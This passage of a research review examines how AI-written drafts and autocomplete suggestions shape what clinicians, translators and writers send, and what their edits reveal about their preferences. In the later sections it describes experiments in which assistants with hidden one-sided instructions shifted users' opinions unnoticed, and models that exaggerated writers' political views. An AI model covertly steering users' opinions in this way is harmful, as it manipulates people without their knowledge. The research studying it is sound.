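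Results elsewhere are mixed. Research at New York University found that AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7 percent, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. At Columbia University's medical centre, patients got answers 29.5 percent sooner when clinicians used the tool, but overall response times rose by 8.6 percent after the centre introduced it. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* attributes the increase partly to the extra work of reviewing drafts. Clinicians may also have used the tool mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway, which would make it look faster than it is.

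### The same doctors with and without a draft

These field studies cannot show what a clinician would have written to the same patient without a draft, but an earlier simulation could. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked six radiation oncologists to answer invented messages from cancer patients. The doctors first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4, the OpenAI model that most of the early pilots used.

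The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words (*p* in the earlier model, with length in place of formality), the drafts 169 (*d*) and the edited replies 160 (*e*). On average, editing shortened the drafts by 9 words, out of a 135-word gap between the drafts and the doctors' own replies, so *k*(1 − *s*) is about 0.07. This is very small, but it is a rough estimate from group averages, and length is only one feature of a reply.

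The content of the edited replies also stayed close to the drafts. Chen and colleagues sorted the content into ten categories, such as patient education and instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies differed clearly from the doctors' own replies but did not differ significantly from the drafts. When doctors had drafts, their agreement with one another about the clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

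Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring and of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They suggest that doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. That may be right, but the doctors were instructed to make each draft clinically acceptable, which is less demanding than making it say what they would have said. A doctor who still preferred her 34-word answer could follow those instructions and leave 160 words in place. The greater agreement isn't conclusive either, since partial editing would also produce it, as with the ghostwritten advertisements.

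The result casts doubt on a common way of predicting how much editing a draft will need. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, estimates the editing load by comparing the model's draft with a reply a clinician wrote. This distance, from *d* to *p*, equals the real amount of editing only if clinicians edit until the draft says what they would have written alone, and the oncologists stopped far short of that. The study found that adapting models to clinicians' replies could cut editing by 26 percent, but the researchers say that someone still needs to measure how long clinicians spend on edits.

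### When an error goes out unedited

The Dartmouth study uses the term "irresponsibility" for the risk that poor text reaches a patient unedited. Biro and colleagues tested for a similar risk in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, in which primary care clinicians reviewed AI drafts, some with planted errors. Some clinicians missed the errors, and some sent faulty drafts unchanged.

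Researchers usually can't tell what a user wanted, but if they plant an error in a draft, they know that no clinician would want to send it to a patient. A clinician who leaves the error in therefore can't have approved of it knowingly. She may have skimmed the draft to save time, or she may have read it carefully and believed it. A researcher could distinguish these by asking her the medical question afterwards. If she answers correctly, she knew better and overlooked the mistake. If she repeats the draft's answer, the draft may have influenced her judgement, or she may have been wrong before she read it. The experiment would therefore also need a group of clinicians who answer the question without seeing the draft.

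An unedited draft is still some evidence that the text is acceptable. How strong that evidence is depends on how often clinicians catch errors and how often they edit drafts that were fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 drafts and 10 of them contain a serious error. Clinicians correct six of those and send four unchanged. They reword 18 of the 90 sound drafts and send the other 72 unchanged. Four of the 76 unedited drafts, or about 5 percent, then contain a serious error, roughly half the rate among all 100 drafts.

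This is useful, but a preference learner that counts all 76 drafts as approved will also learn from the four errors. CIPHER, a system that describes users' preferences from their edits, treats even a lightly edited draft as confirmation that its description is correct. In medicine, a clinician might make a draft's greeting friendlier but leave a wrong dose unchanged.

A missed error in a simulation harms nobody, so clinicians may read less carefully than they would at work, or they may read more carefully because they know someone is watching. But the doctors in Chen and colleagues' study judged that some ordinary drafts, with no planted errors, were dangerous too. In 11 of 156 assessments, they said the draft posed a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's problem was.

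### What the discarded drafts would have shown

Systems that learn preferences from edits also have a problem in clinics, because they can't learn from drafts that clinicians never used. If clinicians write from scratch when a draft is hopeless, the worst drafts will be missing from the editing data.

Suppose a model drafts a 100-word reply to each of ten patient messages. For simplicity, assume the clinician edits thoroughly and the drafts don't influence her, so every reply she sends is exactly the length she wants.

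| Messages | Length she wants | What she does | What the edit log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 words | Trims the draft | 10 words too long |
| 2 | 70 words | Trims the draft | 30 words too long |
| 4 | 20 words | Starts from a blank page | Nothing |

The six drafts in the log were on average about 17 words too long. Across all ten messages, the drafts were on average 42 words too long. A preference learner that shortens its drafts by 17 words will still write 83 words where she wants 20, and she will probably keep discarding those drafts. Collecting more edits won't help, because she discards the drafts that are far too long instead of editing them, so they never enter the log.

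Partial editing would make the estimate worse. If she cut only half the excess words from the drafts she used, the average excess estimated from the log would be about 8 words, even though the drafts she discarded were 80 words too long.

Selection also makes it risky to compare groups of clinicians. In the Dutch hospital, ear, nose and throat specialists started from the draft in 93 percent of their replies and oncologists in 21 percent, although everyone's drafts came from the same set of prompts. The oncologists' edits therefore cover only the minority of messages where they found the draft worth starting from. An analyst who compared only the edits could easily conclude that the two specialties disagreed with the model to a similar degree.

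A hospital can recover some of the missing data because it has both the discarded draft and the reply the clinician wrote. Comparing the two would put the four 20-word replies back into the example. These replies are imperfect evidence of the clinician's prior preferences, since she could see the draft before she chose to start from a blank page. That choice also doesn't always mean she strongly disagreed with the draft, because she may have known that "yes, that's fine" would be enough.

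Ratings can also be informative, because clinicians can rate drafts they don't use. Afshar and colleagues found that after changes to the model's instructions, clinicians gave fewer "thumbs down" ratings but used the drafts no more often. A learner trained only on usage data would have missed this improvement.

### What clinicians change, and what they may not notice

The best source of detail on edits is a study of clinical notes, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *Ambient AI* systems listen to the conversation between patient and clinician and draft a note for the medical record. The researchers compared drafts with finished versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped the changes into 713 edits and labelled each by its content, often with more than one label.

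Most of the edits concerned the patient's care. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40 percent of them, symptoms in 30 percent, medication in 27 percent and diagnoses in 26 percent. Only about 7 percent concerned language and style, and over half of those changed how certain a statement was, for example from "due to" to "likely due to".

Many of these edits correct facts and reveal little about taste, like changing Thursday to Friday in an email. If a clinician changes "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", she is correcting the dose of an epilepsy drug, and a learner that took this as a general preference might put 500 mg in the next patient's note. Hedging is harder to classify. "Likely due to" could be a habit the learner should copy, or it could reflect her judgment about this particular patient.

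The mix of edits may be different for messages, and the number of edits can be a poor guide to which ones matter. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took physicians the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A model trained to weight every edit equally would therefore be heavily influenced by scheduling edits.

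Clinicians also added information the drafts had left out. Neurologists filled in how symptoms had developed over time, and hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with measurements for individual fingers. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not check whether the drafts or the finished notes were correct, so their study cannot show how many omissions clinicians missed.

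Omissions are probably harder to catch than errors. A clinician can check a wrong dose in the draft against the record, but to notice a missing question, she has to think of it herself while reading a fluent reply that seems complete. Omissions also take more work to fix, because she has to write something new. This is an inference from how people review text, and the note study did not test it.

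Omissions are common in drafts. The Dartmouth researchers found that models without special adaptation rarely asked patients follow-up questions, although the models' replies tended to be longer than the clinicians' own (TechTarget, *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden*). In Chen and colleagues' simulation, drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include an instruction to come in for an examination. Because the edited replies were so similar to the drafts in content, the doctors probably left out some of these instructions that they had included when writing alone.

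An edit log doesn't show whether a clinician forgot to add a follow-up question or thought it unnecessary. Researchers could measure how often clinicians forget by deliberately leaving necessary questions out of drafts, much as Biro and colleagues planted errors.

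## Translators who correct machine output instead of translating from scratch

In *post-editing*, a professional translator corrects a machine translation. The translation industry was holding conferences on the practice by 1981, and translators' corrections are the oldest large body of human edits to machine text. Slator's *Welocalize and Duke University Release Benchmark for AI Translation Post-Editing* describes a recent dataset of 206,983 passages of English marketing text, each with a machine translation and a linguist's correction.

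Translation also makes it easier to find out what people write without a draft. The source sentence fixes the content, so a second translator can translate it without seeing the machine's version. Her translation will differ somewhat from what the first translator would have written, but the comparison is fair over many sentences and translators.

### Faster, better and closer to the machine

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, compared correcting machine output with translating from scratch in a controlled experiment. They hired 48 self-described professional translators online, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each person translated 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles. For randomly chosen sentences, the text box already contained a suggestion from Google Translate, which the translator could submit, change or delete.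 For the others, the box was empty.

Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages. It also produced better translations, which was a surprise at the time. Online raters compared the translations of each sentence two at a time, and the post-edited ones ranked higher in every language, though the evidence was weaker for German.

Green and colleagues tested the suggestion's influence by measuring the edit distance between each suggestion and the final translation. Two translations of one sentence will share some words anyway, so the unaided translations served as a baseline. The post-edited translations were significantly closer to the suggestion in all three languages. Because assignment was random, the suggestion must have caused the difference. The translators did more than approve the machine's text, and their versions differed from both the suggestion and the unaided translations.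 Some pasted the suggestion elsewhere and borrowed only parts of it.

Google Translate has changed fundamentally since 2012, so the measured gains in speed and quality are out of date. The study's design is still useful because few later studies assign drafts at random and measure how far both groups' translations are from the draft.

### Post-editese

Translated text tends to differ from text that someone originally wrote in the same language, and linguists call the difference *translationese*. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for a similar difference between post-edited and unaided translations. He used three existing datasets, which covered news and subtitles, and compared the texts on four measures:

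- *Lexical variety* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, or 0.8.
- *Lexical density* is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The same sentence scores 0.6.
- *Length difference* is the gap in length between source and translation, divided by the length of the source.
- *Distance from the source language's grammar* uses only the order of word classes, such as article, noun, verb. Toral measured how unusual that order would be in the source language and subtracted how unusual it would be in the target language. A low score means that the translation follows the grammar of the source language more closely.

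The table shows how far post-edited texts were above or below unaided ones.

| Translation | Editing | Variety | Density | Length difference | Distance from source grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, news | Light | −2.1% | −1.0% | −38.5% | −13.8% |
| English to German, news | Light | −1.8% | −2.5% | −33.4% | −11.3% |
| Spanish to German, news | Light | −1.3% | −4.3% | −25.2% | −8.6% |
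| English to German, subtitles | Light | −3.9% | −3.5% | −3.4% | −6.3% |
| English to French, subtitles | Light | −1.2% | −1.2% | +6.7% | −2.0% |
| Chinese to English, news | Full | −4.8% | −0.5% | −9.9% | −3.3% |

Nearly every figure is negative, so the post-edited texts were generally a little plainer and closer to the source. In all six rows, the machine drafts had even less lexical variety than the post-edited texts. Toral concludes that translators restore some variety but that the draft's influence keeps them from matching the variety of unaided translations.

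Toral points out that several of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The unaided translators in the top three rows worked from Czech originals, while the machines and post-editors worked from German, English or Spanish versions. For the subtitles, professionals did the post-editing but volunteers may have done the unaided translation. The Chinese news articles avoid both problems, and their post-edited versions still had 4.8 percent less variety. Less variety isn't always worse, since a technical manual should use the same term throughout. Toral also cites a 2017 study in which neither translation students nor a trained classifier could tell post-edited news from unaided translations.

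The subtitles allow a rough version of the earlier two-draft calculation, because translators corrected output from both neural and older statistical systems. In German, the neural drafts had 12.2 percent less variety than the unaided translations, and the statistical drafts had 9.6 percent less. After editing, the gaps were 4.2 and 3.5 percent. So about 27 percent of the difference between the two kinds of draft remained after editing, and about 33 percent did in French. This puts *k*(1 − *s*), the share of the distance to the prior preference that an edit covers, at roughly 0.7, compared with 0.07 for the length of the oncologists' replies.

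If the relationship is linear, the calculation also predicts the variety of translations made without a draft. In both languages, the prediction is within about 1.2 percent of what Toral measured. This is encouraging for the simple model, but the fit may be partly luck, because the two kinds of system differed in more than variety and the comparison includes the volunteers' work.

### Drafts by large language models

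Translations by large language models still differ from human translations. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites work by Kong and Macken (2025) in which classifiers distinguished the two almost perfectly. That result is for unedited output and doesn't show how much of the difference remains after a professional corrects it.

Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared the published Italian translation of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* with machine drafts that professional literary translators had corrected. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Mistral. The published translation had 738 words associated with emotions, and editing raised Mistral's count from 636 to 731. But editing also made Mistral's text longer, and emotion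 words made up between 31 and 34 percent of all words in every version. The counts are therefore weak evidence of whether the translators restored the author's emotional tone.

The word-overlap scores are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, the GPT-4 draft scored 28.6 for overlap with the published translation and the Mistral draft scored 15.9. The edited versions scored 25.7 and 21.2, so about a third of the gap remained. That is close to the figures for the subtitles, although the measure is different and this is one excerpt from one novel.

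Post-editing also made the GPT-4 text less similar to the published translation. The editors presumably had their own tastes, so a single published translation is a poor guide to what each of them would have written.

Editing still saves time when a language model writes the draft. *Extending CREAMT* (2025) found that professional literary translators took significantly less time to edit such drafts than to translate from scratch. Better drafts give a translator even less reason to start over, so it is at least as important as it was in 2013 to ask what her edits show about her preferences.

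### Instructions, pay and judgement

A translator may stay close to the machine's text because someone told her to. The translators who edited the European news articles in Toral's data were told to make only the edits needed for acceptable quality. The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, also recommends using as much of the machine output as possible. Under instructions like these, an unchanged sentence means that the translator found it acceptable, though she might have phrased it quite differently herself.

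Instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Green and colleagues let translators delete the suggestion, but their translations still stayed closer to it than unaided ones did. The Chinese news articles still had less variety after full editing, which goes beyond the minimum.

Pay is harder to rule out. Translators are usually paid by the word, and Green and colleagues offered 8.5 cents per English word, or about $52 for the whole job. Finishing in two hours instead of three would raise someone's hourly pay from about $17 to $26. The rate was the same with and without a suggestion, so everyone had a reason to hurry, but only those with a suggestion could save time by leaving the machine's words alone. None of these studies compared pay by the word with pay by the hour. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, changing the bonus changed how much of a draft people kept, so pay could well matter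 here too.

The remaining explanation is that the suggestion changed how the translator thought the sentence should read. The quality rankings offer some support for this. If translators had mostly kept phrases they knew were worse than their own, raters should have ranked the results lower, but they ranked them higher. However, a translator can prefer her own phrasing even when raters don't, and can leave a good sentence unchanged while still preferring another.

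The 2013 experiment shows that suggestions change what translators submit, and that instructions to edit minimally weren't the cause. It can't show whether the translators were saving effort or had really changed their minds, because nobody asked them to choose between finished versions.

### From a correction to a preference pair

A common way to train language models is to show people two outputs and ask which is better. This works less well for translation, where one version may be more fluent and the other more faithful, and raters often disagree. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) proposes using post-edits, the corrections translators make to machine drafts, instead. A translator who corrects a draft presumably thinks the result is better, so the corrected version is treated as preferred and the draft as rejected. Berger and colleagues call such preferences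 "reliable by construction".

They tested the idea on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian translations with corrections. Translators had left only 6 percent of the German drafts unedited, compared with 57 percent of the Russian ones. An unedited draft can't form a preference pair because both texts would be identical.

Corrections appear to be better than drafts on average. On an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100, the corrections scored 95.6 in German and the drafts 92.8. In Russian, the scores were 95.3 and 93.1. But in *QE4PE* (2025), another study of professional post-editors, quality ratings for drafts and corrections had similar distributions, so some corrections may have been matters of taste or made no real difference.

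Saying that a translator prefers her correction to every other possible translation assumes much more than saying she prefers it to the machine's draft. A preference pair requires only the weaker assumption, but Berger and colleagues got their best results by first training the model to imitate the corrections, which treats them as targets. The trained model then scored slightly higher than the corrections. The measure is itself a language model and may be biased towards machine-like prose, but the result suggests that the translators had not written the best available version.

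### One sentence in three versions

Green and colleagues give a real example. The English source begins "The latter may range from loss of train of thought", where "the latter" means disorganised thinking and speech. The table shows the machine's French, the translator's correction, and an unaided translation invented for this report as a comparison.

| Version | French text | What a learner can take from it |
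|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée | Nothing about the translator until she edits it |
| Correction | Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée | The plural is better than the singular, and "fil" is better than "train" |
| Unaided translation (invented) | Parfois, la personne perd simplement le fil de ses idées | She would make the person the subject and use a verb |

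The machine translated "train" literally, as a railway train, though the patient had lost their train of thought. The translator replaced it with *fil* ("thread"), the word used in the French idiom. She changed four of the eleven words, an edit rate of 36 percent on the usual measure, which divides the number of word edits by the length of the text.

Comparing the draft with the correction gives a learner good evidence about those four words but almost none about the other seven, including *la perte de* ("the loss of"), which follows the English construction. A learner that imitates the whole correction treats that phrase as her choice too. Her unaided version would show that she might say "the person simply loses the thread of their ideas", although it wouldn't show what was wrong with the draft. Even all three versions together wouldn't show whether she prefers her own sentence to the correction,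 because after reading *la perte du fil* she may think it is just as good.

Imitating corrections becomes a practical problem when a better model replaces the one that wrote the drafts. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) uses about 24,000 Hindi corrections of output from Amazon's older translation systems. Of these, 55 percent were closer to the old draft than to a newer language model's translation, and 24 percent were closer to the newer model's. The researchers conclude that post-editors correct drafts instead of retranslating. That is plausible, but they had no unaided translations for comparison, and those might also have been closer to the old system's output.

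The training results are stronger evidence. Training the newer model to imitate the corrections raised the share of its translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points. A method that used the same corrections to teach the model what to avoid, while keeping it close to its own output, raised the share by 14.9 points, although the pass rate for accuracy fell by 5.4 points and the rates for four other checks fell by up to 2. Dhaipule and colleagues had selected Hindi corrections that made the style more modern, so even edits chosen for their style were poor examples to copy whole. Some still used a formal Hindi word for "enter" where the style guide specifies the English word in Hindi script. The translators may have worked under different guidelines, or they may have seen no reason to change a word that was already correct.

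## Biased autocomplete and the opinions of the people who use it

None of the translation studies asked translators afterwards which wording they preferred. Experiments with *autocomplete* have asked people a similar question about their opinions. Autocomplete suggests a phrase or sentence as someone types, and the writer can accept it with a keystroke or ignore it.

With autocomplete, the writer starts from a blank page and each suggestion depends on what she has just typed, so there is no complete machine draft to compare with the finished text. But as with a full draft, the model proposes text, keeping that text takes less work than replacing it, and the software records what she accepted. If her post ends up closer to the suggestions than it would have been without them, she may have accepted them to save typing, or she may have come to see the subject differently.

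A survey afterwards helps separate these, because ticking "yes" takes no more effort than ticking "no". But the surveys in these experiments covered opinions rather than style, so they can't show whether someone who keeps accepting formal phrases comes to like formal emails.

### Two assistants and one topic

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States whether social media is good for society. Participants wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock Reddit page. The researchers randomly gave 508 of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media and 491 an assistant whose suggestions criticised it. The other 507 wrote without help.

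Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and the other had one to explain why it is bad. The suggestions drifted towards the participant's view whenever she argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after she stopped typing, and she could accept it word by word with the tab key.

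A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences in the posts. Unaided writers argued in 28 percent of their sentences that social media is good and in 38 percent that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios. If so, about 44 percent of sentences written with the favourable assistant were favourable, and about 55 percent of those written with the critical assistant were critical.

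Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence as 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for both or neither. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, toward the opinion it favored.

The two assistants resemble the pair of randomly assigned drafts in the formality example. Judges found that 86 percent of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, so the average suggestion was roughly 0.8 or −0.8 on the same scale. The two assistants' suggestions were therefore about 1.6 apart, and the posts were 0.58 apart, so a little over a third of the difference in suggestions appeared in the posts. The real share is probably higher, because the model's completions of half-typed sentences were less one-sided.

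Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took 11.5 percent entirely from the model. In the remaining quarter, they typically typed a few words and let the model finish the sentence. About one person in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model.

Convenience explains some of the effect on the posts. Among people who finished in under 160 seconds, the average moved by 0.38, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants set their own pace, so the quick writers may also have cared less about the topic. But four minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences, and the suggestions still clearly affected the slower writers' posts.

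### What people said afterwards

After the writing task, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of the people who had written alone, 35 percent said it was and 33 percent said it wasn't. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 percent said it was. On a numerical scale, answers moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 with the critical one.

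The effect on opinions was less than half the effect on the posts. The comparison is rough because the post's score averages several sentences, while the opinion comes from a single question and is therefore noisier. Even so, a preference learner that treated the posts as plain statements of opinion would probably have overestimated how much people had changed their minds. The results look like the mixture in the email example, where the user's target has moved but she has also left some text that doesn't match it.

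Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had believed beforehand, so that participants wouldn't feel bound by an earlier answer. These recollections also differed between the groups, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If the recollections shifted in the same direction as current opinions, which seems likely, subtracting them from those opinions would have missed about two-thirds of the change. Asking users after they have seen a draft what they wanted beforehand may therefore be a poor way to find out.

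Few participants noticed that the suggestions were biased. Among those who agreed with the suggestions, only 10 percent said they were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed, 30 percent said this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. About a third of participants who agreed with the suggestions thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed.

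Only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researchers. This lack of awareness also means that developers of writing tools can't detect this kind of influence by asking users about it.

### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

In the 2023 experiment, people with an assistant read arguments that the others didn't, and reading those arguments in a leaflet might have changed their minds just as much. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in the first of two preregistered experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026).

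The 1,485 participants in that experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided; a second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing; and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make the purpose harder to guess.

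People with autocomplete ended up closer than the unaided group to the position the suggestions favoured. Dolan reports a difference of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of around one point, as they often do on such scales, that would be roughly twice the effect in the 2023 experiment. The shift was also larger with autocomplete than with the list of arguments.

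The second experiment measured how much each person's opinion changed. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before the writing task, which should have weakened their commitment to those answers. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Participants' opinions moved towards the side the suggestions favoured. The control group showed no such movement, so the shift was not the drift back from extremes that misled the flight instructors.

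Most participants again called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

#### People who accepted nothing

About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted no suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions also shifted. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also describes a shift among people who used none of the suggested text.

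This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may differ on average from the control group. In the 2023 experiment, though, people who disagreed with the suggestions accepted fewer of them. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the favoured position than the control group did, which would make their shift harder to detect.

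The finding makes it harder to infer a writer's prior preferences from her text. If the suggestions changed her opinion, her essay may reflect the changed opinion even if she used none of the model's text. An essay like this, with a retained share of zero, otherwise seems to be the best evidence in the log of what she preferred beforehand. The same doubt applies to replies that clinicians write from a blank page after seeing a draft.

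### Why a suggestion might change someone's mind

The suggestions may change people's opinions simply by informing them. A writer who hadn't thought about cyberbullying might read a sentence about it and reasonably think less of social media. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because the suggestions affected posts from the first sentence and the effect did not grow as people read more. This is limited evidence because it concerns what people wrote, and someone can accept a critical opening sentence long before she changes her mind.

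The list of arguments in the 2026 experiment is a better test. If reading the arguments were enough to produce the whole shift, the list should have shifted opinions as much as autocomplete did, and it didn't. The arguments may still have produced part of the shift, with something about the writing process adding the rest.

The people who read the list also wrote an essay afterward, so writing alone can't explain the difference. But autocomplete presented its arguments during the task, close to the sentence the writer was working on, and closer in time to the survey. Any of these features could have made the arguments more memorable. A tighter comparison would show the same suggestions at the same moments to people who could read them but not insert them.

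People may also persuade themselves when they take up a suggested point. They have to explain it, find an example and connect it to their own lives, and the reasons they come up with may convince them more than the original sentence did. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people that show how this could happen. Each participant wrote with an assistant that favoured or criticised social media and then watched a replay of the session with an interviewer. One man described accepting a general sentence about social media connecting people and then writing about his own experience to explain why he agreed with it.

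Bhat and colleagues found that when a suggestion appeared, participants often stopped developing their own ideas and considered whether they agreed with it. This is easier than working out what they thought about the subject. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A post written this way can misrepresent the writer's overall view even if she believes every sentence in it.

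Editing often left the suggested claim in place. One participant accepted "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms, but his edited sentence still described social media as good for society. A preference learner that compared the two versions might infer from the one-word deletion that he liked shorter sentences.

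Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale by reanalysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as loneliness and access to news. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic raised the odds that a participant wrote about it by a factor of 3.97. When they counted only words participants typed themselves, the factor was 1.65.

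Some of this association may run the other way. The suggestions continued what the participant had already typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would have received more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, but those figures include suggested text that participants accepted. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal.

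The timings fit the interviews. Participants took about 31 percent of their text from the model on average but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimated that this would have been only 72 seconds if participants had paused no more than the control group did. They attribute the extra 40 seconds or so to reading and judging suggestions.

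A third possibility is that people change their opinions to match what they have just written. One explanation is *self-perception theory*, which holds that people with no firm opinion work out what they think partly by looking at their own behaviour, so a writer who sees a favourable post under her name concludes that she must be fairly favourable. Another is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding a view that conflicts with one's own behaviour, which people can relieve by changing the view.

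This differs from persuading oneself because it doesn't require new reasons. Someone who accepted five sentences with the tab key and added nothing could still infer an opinion from the result. Such an inference can't easily explain a shift among people who accepted nothing, unless the suggestions also changed the sentences they wrote themselves. Bhat and colleagues' results make that plausible. But two people in the interviews disagreed with the suggestions and wrote against them, so people who take up a suggested topic don't always adopt the suggested opinion.

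Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She mentions one version of dissonance in which people consciously adjust their survey answers to match their essays. In that case, some of the measured shift would come from a wish to appear consistent, and the person's opinion might not have changed.

Separating the explanations would require an experiment that controls what people do with a suggestion. Some participants could accept ready-made sentences without adding to them, while others developed the same points in their own words and then saw the software discard what they had written. Opinion change mainly in the first group would favor agreement with the finished text as the explanation, while change mainly in the second would favor thinking up reasons.

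### What warnings did

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to reduce the effect, since similar warnings had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after it. Opinions shifted about as much in both groups as they did without a warning.

A writer who has been warned that the suggestions lean one way still doesn't know what she would have thought without them. To correct for the influence, she would have to estimate how much of her opinion came from the assistant, and most participants in these experiments believed that none of it did. Wanting to be accurate may not be enough, since paying participants for accuracy didn't help even in the wheel experiment.

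Warnings have also failed with full paragraphs, which are closer to the drafts in the rest of these cases. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in the United Kingdom to write about political proposals. Each participant first rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view.

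The 1,501 writers in the main study edited the model's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of the edits were small. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. Other people, who didn't know that a model was involved, rated the writers as more extreme and more confident when reading the AI-assisted paragraphs than when reading the unaided ones. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

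In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a disclaimer, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. The disclaimer had no reliable effect on how often they edited or on which version they preferred.

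Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions. The disclaimers in the British study came close to that and still failed, but Röttger and colleagues measured what people did with the text and did not test whether their opinions had changed.

The choice between finished paragraphs is close to the test proposed for the formal email. The writer had already written her own version, so keeping the model's saved her no work, and partial editing can't explain why she chose it. Anchoring could explain her choice, or she may have wanted a clear, well-informed paragraph all along and lacked the skill to write one. In just over half of the cases in which writers preferred the model's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

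The writers couldn't choose a version that combined the model's clear prose with their own degree of conviction. Röttger and colleagues tried to provide one in a further study with 769 writers. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration, which is consistent with evidence they cite that models change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. In a second method, the model wrote several versions, and software chose the one that it predicted readers would judge closest to the writer's own position. This reduced the exaggeration by 55 percent.

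The change also made the paragraphs less popular. Writers preferred the model's version to their own 49 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent without the change. The chosen versions made writers seem less extreme than the ordinary AI paragraphs did, but also less clear and confident, and people liked seeming clear and confident. A preference learner that counts acceptance as success would therefore favour the versions that exaggerate people's opinions, even though many of them object to the exaggeration when asked.

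### How far the results extend

The autocomplete experiments used deliberately one-sided suggestions. An ordinary email assistant probably has weaker leanings that vary by topic, so a single session with it should change opinions less. But people use these assistants every day, and nobody knows whether small effects add up or fade between sessions.

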